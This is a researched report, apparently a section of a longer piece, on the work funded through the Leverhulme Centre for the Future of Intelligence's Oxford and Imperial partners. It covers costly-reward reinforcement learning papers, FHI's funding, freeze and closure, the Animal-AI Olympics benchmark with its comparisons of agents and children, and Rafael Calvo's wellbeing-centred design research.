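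With n pulls left, the same calculation gives the look a value of (n − 1)/4, which is 1 with five pulls left and 0 at the last pull. Because this value falls with each pull, the best strategy for such machines, as Krueger and colleagues point out, is to do all the looking first and then never look again.

Schulze and Evans (2018) explain in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* why the usual ways of exploring fail here. One popular principle is optimism, or acting as if uncertain options were good. An optimistic agent would assume that B pays 1, pull it 20 times and never pay to look. An agent that guesses at random which world it is in and acts on the guess would not pay to look either, since it treats the answer as already known. An agent that learns purely by trial and error learns not to look, because pulling an arm and looking always earns c less than pulling the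 same arm without looking.

Real cases are harder than the example because payoffs are noisy. A single look seldom changes which arm the agent rates best, so an agent that considers only the value of the next look stops looking too early. Krueger and colleagues proposed a rule that estimates how many looks in a row it would take to change the agent's choice. The agent keeps looking while the cost of that many looks is small compared with what it expects to lose by choosing an arm now. In their tests, this rule never quite beat its rivals, but it was more robust to changes in the cost of a look.

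Some of the difficulty is unavoidable. Over n pulls, the worst-case loss compared with always choosing the best arm grows like n^(2/3), rather than n^(1/2) when rewards can be seen without a penalty. Ignoring constants, the loss over a million pulls is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

In problems with many steps, the agent also has to work out which rewards matter. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so it would be pointless to pay to learn the reward for being there. Schulze and Evans built a planner that simulates possible futures, including how the agent would use what it learns. On 25 random problems with five states and three actions each, the planner scored 60.2 on average, while a crude rule of checking every reward the first few times it came up scored 55.7. On their largest test, which had a much longer horizon, the planner scored 32.9 and the crude rule 42.9. The benefit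 of learning a reward comes many steps later, and the planner could not simulate far enough ahead to find it reliably.

The original set-up is also restrictive. The agent sees a reward immediately or never, and can ask only about what it is doing at that moment, so a person would have to be available throughout. Krueger and colleagues called their work preliminary and warned against reading their experiments as a rigorous evaluation.

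Later researchers have studied a related problem, in which the agent is penalised for observing the state of the world rather than for observing the reward. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020) found that an agent could learn about as fast as standard methods and achieve a better return after penalties. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) cites the 2016 workshop paper.

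### Who paid for the two lines of work

None of the three Oxford papers acknowledges the Leverhulme Trust.

| Paper | First presented or posted | Support acknowledged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orseau and Armstrong | June 2016 | no grant; thanks to Alexander Tamas |
| Krueger and colleagues | 2016 | Future of Life Institute |
| Schulze and Evans | March 2018 | FHI, Future of Life Institute, Dyson |

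The dates make it very unlikely that *Safely interruptible agents* (2016) came out of CFI. According to Oxford's record, the conference accepted the paper on 6 May 2016 and met from 25 to 29 June, over three months before CFI opened. The Future of Humanity Institute also announced it as the work of its "Alexander Tamas Fellow", so Armstrong's post was named after a different donor.

The active learning paper credits the Future of Life Institute with supporting three of its four authors. The fourth, Jan Leike, joined FHI in 2016 and had moved to DeepMind before CFI's research posts were due to start in April 2017. The paper by Schulze and Evans comes closest to a link with Leverhulme funding, because Evans thanks FHI for its support and FHI's general funds may have included some Leverhulme money.

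CFI's project description remains the main connection. Work beyond these papers may also be part of it, since Armstrong was still extending his research on interruptibility in early 2017.

### Policy work and the malicious-use report

FHI and CFI worked together on the misuse of AI. In February 2017 FHI hosted a workshop, organised with CFI and CSER, on "bad actors", meaning states or others who might use AI to do harm. FHI brought in more than 30 experts and promised a report. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on how to forecast, prevent and mitigate such uses, followed in February 2018, with Miles Brundage of FHI as lead author. FHI still lists it among its key papers.

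It is less clear who funded the event. FHI had hired Brundage for the Strategic AI Research Centre, which the Future of Life Institute financed, and FHI described the event in its 2016 review as that centre's workshop. Leverhulme may have paid for some of the time CFI's staff spent on it.

FHI's largest policy effort was its Governance of AI Program, which Allan Dafoe, a political scientist from Yale, came to Oxford to set up in 2017. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant paid for part of the programme, and one of the largest parts of the 2018 awards was for biosecurity and governance staff. The Value Alignment project is the only CFI project that FHI clearly helped to lead.

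### The freeze and the closure

FHI was administratively part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and by Sandberg's account the relationship wore the institute down. Staff joked about a unit called "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. The 2018 donation was the largest in the Faculty's history at the time, but Sandberg writes that much of it stayed unspent because the Faculty had little capacity to process new hires and later stopped them.

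The Faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020. The governance team, by then FHI's largest, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Other senior and junior researchers left too. In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Sandberg himself calls this account neither unbiased nor complete, and the Faculty may well explain the freeze differently. The freeze also seems to have had exceptions, because Open Philanthropy made a $3.1 million grant for FHI's early-career researchers through the university in 2021. A separate $400,000 for administration went through an outside charity. Timelines attributes the closure to internal challenges in 2023, including a controversy involving Bostrom. Those challenges might have affected the final decision, but they cannot explain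 a freeze that began three years earlier.

Open Philanthropy had noticed different weaknesses at FHI in 2017 but backed it anyway. Its staff thought that junior researchers worked without much supervision and that a substantial part of the institute's most important work came from Bostrom, who chose to spend little time guiding others.

### Off the list of spokes

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence still named Oxford as a partner in a job advertisement that closed on 26 February 2023, but by November 2025 it no longer counted Oxford among its spokes. FHI's closure, about midway between those dates, is the most likely reason for the change. Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy still listed the Oxford Martin School as a partner in June 2025, but that listing was probably out of date.

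FHI closed with two and a half years of the ten-year term left, and it is unclear what happened to any money still set aside for Oxford. Cambridge may have kept it or moved it to another partner, or Oxford may already have spent its full share. If the hiring freeze also applied to posts funded by the Leverhulme grant, some of the money could have gone unspent, as happened with much of Open Philanthropy's money.

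## Imperial College: testing AI with tasks from animal research

Imperial's group has the clearest link to the Leverhulme grant of the three partner groups, because its main paper cites the grant by number. Imperial's share of the money does not seem to be public. The group's leader, Murray Shanahan, is a professor of cognitive robotics. He joined the AI company DeepMind in 2017 and kept his Imperial chair part-time, according to Edge's *Murray Shanahan*. He probably led the group part-time for most of the grant's term.

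Matthew Crosby, a postdoctoral researcher at Imperial on CFI's Kinds of Intelligence programme, seems to have done much of the work. The University of Cambridge lists ten people from six universities on the programme, with Marta Halina of Cambridge as director. It names the Leverhulme Trust and the Templeton World Charity Foundation as funders but gives no amounts.

### Why a game score is weak evidence

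The programme aims to map the possible kinds of intelligence, whether biological, artificial or a mixture. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Kinds of intelligence*, this should make it easier to predict how AI will develop and to judge its benefits and risks. To compare animals, people and machines, researchers need tests that all three can take.

AI researchers had mostly tested their systems on games. By 2019 AI systems could beat people at chess, Go and many Atari games, but developers usually tested a system on the game it had practised, or on something very close to it. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) used a small maze experiment to show that a high score on such a test can be rather weak evidence of broader skill. They trained one agent on randomly generated 2×2 mazes until it solved 99% of them. It then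 solved 78% of 3×3 mazes, 55% of scrambled mazes and 41% of circular ones.

A second agent had trained only among randomly placed walls and had never seen a maze. It scored 64%, 70%, 53% and 39% on the same four kinds of maze. It trailed the specialist by 35 points on 2×2 mazes, but by only two on scrambled and circular ones. Beyret and colleagues stress how little it lost on the harder mazes, but it never outscored the specialist, so varied training alone did not solve the problem.

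Psychologists who study animals have long had a similar problem. An animal may get food out of an apparatus because it has figured out how it works, or because it is repeating something it learned by trial and error, as Crosby explained in IEEE Spectrum's *Animal-AI Olympics Tests AI on Intelligence Tasks for Crows and Chimps*. Experimenters therefore remove giveaway cues such as smells, test the same skill in several ways, and often count only the animal's first attempt. The Imperial and Cambridge researchers wanted to use these methods to test AI.

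### The arena and its tests

The Animal-AI Environment is a simulated, walled square arena, 40 units on each side, with realistic gravity, friction and collisions. The agent is a ball one unit across. At each step it receives a picture of what is in front of it and a reading of its own speed. It can push itself forwards, backwards or not at all, and turn six degrees left, six degrees right or not at all, which makes nine possible actions. It can move objects only by bumping into them.

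Green and yellow balls stand for food, and both add to the score. Green food ends the test, while yellow food ends it only if it is the last piece. An agent that touches a red ball or a red patch of floor loses points and the test ends. On an orange patch, it loses points for as long as it stays there. The agent also loses 1/T of a point per step, where T is the time limit. In a test of 500 steps with food worth 2 points, an agent that reaches the food after 100 steps scores 2 − 100/500 = 1.8, and one that never finds it scores −1. An agent passes if its score is above a mark set for that test.

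The researchers built 300 tests from walls, ramps, tunnels, boxes and L- and U-shaped blocks, each in three slightly different versions, making 900 in all. They sorted them into ten categories that get roughly harder. The first four cover reaching food in an open arena, choosing the better reward, getting past obstacles and avoiding harmful areas. The fifth covers spatial reasoning, such as working out that food must be behind a wall because it is nowhere else. The next two repeat earlier kinds of test, one with changed colours and shapes and the other with the lights going out. The last three cover object permanence (knowing that things still exist when they are out of sight), telling larger quantities from smaller ones, and causal reasoning, such as using a block as a tool.

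Competitors could train their agents in any arena they liked, but they did not see the tests. A private server showed them only how many tests an agent had passed. Hiding the tests kept the comparison with animals close, since animals don't know the task in advance either, as Crosby, Beyret and Halina (2019) point out in *The Animal-AI Olympics*. It also prevented developers from training an agent on the tests themselves.

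### Food that moves out of sight

In a simplified object permanence test, the agent stands on a platform between two walls and watches green food roll behind the left one. It cannot climb back up once it steps down on either side. To pass, it has to step down on the left and go around the wall before time runs out.

An agent that forgets whatever it can't see has no reason to prefer either side. If it chooses at random, it has a one in two chance of passing each version and a one in eight chance of passing all three. But an agent that always turns left will pass every version in which the food rolls left. Another might keep moving towards the last place it saw food, which takes it to the edge of the correct wall without any idea that the food still exists.

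More varied tests can rule out such tricks. In one experiment, psychologists tested chicks only a few days old with two screens, one of them too small to hide the object. An animal that understands what happened should search behind the larger screen. Passing one test is therefore weak evidence of object permanence, and passing many tests with different designs is much stronger evidence.

Failing a test can also be misleading. In one of the real tests, the food dropped into a hole, and the agent that won the competition circled on a large ramp instead of looking for it. Its developer had rewarded it in training for moving upwards, so it may have failed because it had learned to favour ramps too strongly.

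### The 2019 competition

Crosby, Beyret and Halina announced that the Animal-AI Olympics would run from June to November 2019. They wrote that AI had made great progress on the hard problems and that "it is now time to tackle the easy ones". Crosby, Beyret and colleagues reported in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (2020) that sixty teams took part. Most teams used reinforcement learning. Denys Makoviichuk won with an agent named Trrrrr. The runner-up, ironbar, also won a prize for the most biologically inspired entry.

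Crosby and colleagues regrouped the tests into twelve types and published results for each type, without an overall winning score. They compared the entrants with a simple program that adds up the colours on the left and right of its view, then moves towards food and away from harmful objects. The averages below cover only the entrants that beat this program overall.

| Type of test | Simple program | Average entrant | Best entrant |
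| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Y-shaped mazes | 73% | 76% | 88% |
| Introductory | 57% | 61% | 76% |
| Lights going out | 29% | 41% | 58% |
| Changed colours or surroundings | 27% | 35% | 54% |
| Radial mazes | 7% | 31% | 52% |
| Waiting for a better reward | 32% | 29% | 50% |
| Comparing quantities | 41% | 41% | 50% |
| Support and gravity | 41% | 31% | 44% |
| Detours | 0% | 18% | 31% |
| Finding food by elimination | 0% | 14% | 26% |
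| Object permanence | 0% | 8% | 26% |
| Tool use | 1% | 3% | 10% |

Even these better entrants did worse on average than the simple program in the tests of gravity and waiting. Many of them failed to recognise food in the upper half of their view, presumably because they had trained with food on the ground. In the tests of comparing quantities, the simple program did as well as the average entrant by following the side with more food colour, so an agent can pass many of these tests without counting anything.

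Only the agents Trrrrr and ironbar scored fairly evenly across categories. Outside the introductory tests and the mazes, no agent reliably solved every version of a test. Ironbar had the best result for object permanence, with 23 passes out of 90, and the top ten teams averaged 9%, according to the Animal-AI Olympics website.

### Children and the competition agents

Beyret and colleagues had put human performance on the tests close to 100%. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues checked this in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) by having children aged six to ten play 40 of the tests online, four from each category. They excluded children who failed the basic food tests and compared the remaining 52 with 30 of the competition agents.

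The children earned 61% of the available points on average, and the agents earned 34%. The two groups did about equally well at reaching food and choosing between rewards, but the children did significantly better in the other eight categories. Trrrrr and ironbar each scored about as well as a child at the 22nd percentile. Age made no clear difference to the children's scores.

The tests were much harder for children than Beyret and colleagues had suggested. The children's average score was below the average pass mark, but at least six children passed each of the 40 tests. Both top agents beat the average child on some tests in which the lights went out, perhaps because the agents received exact readings of their speed while the children had to watch a display.

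The children had twice as much time as the agents, to allow for slower reactions, and could learn from one test to the next. They played at home, so a parent or older sibling may have helped. However, dropping the weakest entries made the AI group look better than the competition as a whole. The gap is so large that the children would probably still be ahead without these differences, but its exact size means little.

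### Newer systems

In *The Animal-AI Environment* (2025), Voudouris, Slater and colleagues ran newer learning methods on all 900 tests. The strongest was Dreamer-v3, which learns a model of its surroundings and had achieved record results in Minecraft. It trained for 25 million steps on arenas that included one version of every test, an advantage that no competitor had in 2019, but it would still have come 25th out of 64. A program with hand-written rules would have come 27th, and a standard learning method 61st, one place below an agent that acted at random.

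The researchers also estimated each agent's odds of passing a test, relative to the random agent:

| Agent | Odds relative to random |
| --- | --- |
| Children aged 6–10 | 47 |
| Trrrrr and ironbar | 22 |
| Dreamer-v3 | 6.5 |
| Hand-written rules | 6.2 |

Dreamer-v3 might have done better with more training or a better sequence of training arenas. Trrrrr had trained for 70 million steps on arenas that its developer designed for it. The comparison is between whole training efforts, so it does not show that Dreamer-v3 is the weaker method.

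In 2024, Mecattaf and colleagues used the environment to test language models that can interpret images, but AI has advanced so much since then that results from that year are a poor guide to current models. A fair test of a current model would need new tasks, because the original 900 became public after the competition. Crosby and colleagues planned a new hidden set for this reason.

Others have built on the environment itself. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) gives the agent limbs, which makes moving around part of the problem. It describes the 2019 results as disappointing but says that the best agents did about as well as children at comparing quantities. That is hard to reconcile with the 40-test comparison, where Trrrrr and ironbar both scored at the children's 11th percentile in that category.

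### Does a test measure the ability it is named after?

An agent might pass a test in a simulated arena without having the ability being tested, or fail despite having it. Voudouris and colleagues found signs of both in the comparison with children.

Trrrrr did well on a test in which it had to get around a fence to reach food, but very poorly when it and the food had roughly swapped places. Two other tests required an agent to leave the green food alone until more valuable yellow food had rolled within reach. Ironbar passed one and Trrrrr failed it, while Trrrrr passed the other, in which the lights went out, and ironbar failed. An agent with a general ability to wait should have passed both, so Voudouris and colleagues suspect that the results depended on something about the exact layouts.

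Failures are harder to interpret. On average, the children did badly on two tests in which they had to push a hook-shaped block to get food out of a red area. Human infants can solve similar string-pulling problems with real objects at about 42 weeks. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that the blocks were too big for a player to see the whole scene at once, and the game has no action for pulling. The children's results also fell into two loose groups, which were associated with experience of joystick games but not with age, so the tests partly measure skill at video games.

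They argue in defence that testing children and AI systems in the same arena is at least fairer than comparing an AI's score with a child's behaviour in a laboratory. They also propose to study the paths that players take, because a slow, sensible search and fast, aimless movement can earn the same score. Beyret and colleagues had already recommended using many tests per skill and reading an agent's results as a profile, since an agent may pass a few tests by luck.

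*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) uses the results of 68 competition agents on 69 of the simpler tests. Its method relates the features of each test to the abilities it requires, then infers a profile for each agent that can predict its performance on other tests.

This is a good answer to the worry about lucky passes, because a trick that works in one layout will usually fail in others. It is less convincing for failures, because if the controls or the camera get in the way of a skill, repeating the test in other layouts won't remove the problem.

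### Who paid, and where the work went

The competition paper acknowledges support from CFI and the Leverhulme Trust "under Grant RC-2015-067", and names no other funder. The grant number fits a research centre award made in 2015. All six authors list CFI as an affiliation. Crosby, Beyret and Shanahan were at Imperial, two were at Cambridge, and José Hernández-Orallo was in Valencia, which was not a spoke. The acknowledgement leaves little doubt that Leverhulme money helped pay for the competition research, but it doesn't specify whose salary the grant covered.

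Later papers had more funders. The comparison with children credits a British research council studentship, DARPA and a Kinds of Intelligence award numbered G108086. That number does not resemble the Leverhulme Trust's grant numbers and may be Cambridge's own. Leverhulme and Templeton both funded the programme, so the award could contain money from either. The Dreamer-v3 paper acknowledges the same three sources, plus a separate Templeton grant and public funds from Spain and the EU.

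By May 2022 Crosby, Beyret and Shanahan were all working for DeepMind, which was also one of the programme's industry partners. Development of the environment continued after they left because researchers at Cambridge took over most of it. Shanahan is still CFI's co-lead at Imperial.

### Design and wellbeing

The other co-lead is Rafael Calvo, a professor at Imperial's Dyson School of Design Engineering, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Rafael Calvo*. He studies the ethical problems that new technology creates and how to design technology that supports people's wellbeing in mental health, medicine and education. He also spent a sabbatical at CFI in Cambridge, according to CogX's *Rafael Calvo*.

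Autonomy matters in this work because an app can hold people's attention without doing them good. Someone who opens an app fifty times a day and wishes they didn't is highly engaged, but the app is probably bad for their autonomy. In 2018 Calvo published a paper on designing for motivation, engagement and wellbeing with Dorian Peters, who is affiliated with both CFI and Imperial, and Richard Ryan, a psychologist who co-founded self-determination theory. The theory holds that people need to feel in control of their choices, capable, and connected to others.

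Much of Calvo's other research is about health. The publications listed on his Imperial College London page, *Professor Rafael A. Calvo*, include work on an asthma app that young patients helped design, a study of what people want from sleep apps, and a 2021 survey in the UK and Israel suggesting that vaccine passports might backfire.

The same profile lists CFI among Calvo's current grants, so CFI seems to have funded Imperial's design school as well as its computing department. The profile gives no amount or dates, and it doesn't show which papers, if any, the grant supported. Several of the papers date from 2018 or earlier, when Calvo was probably still working mainly at the University of Sydney.
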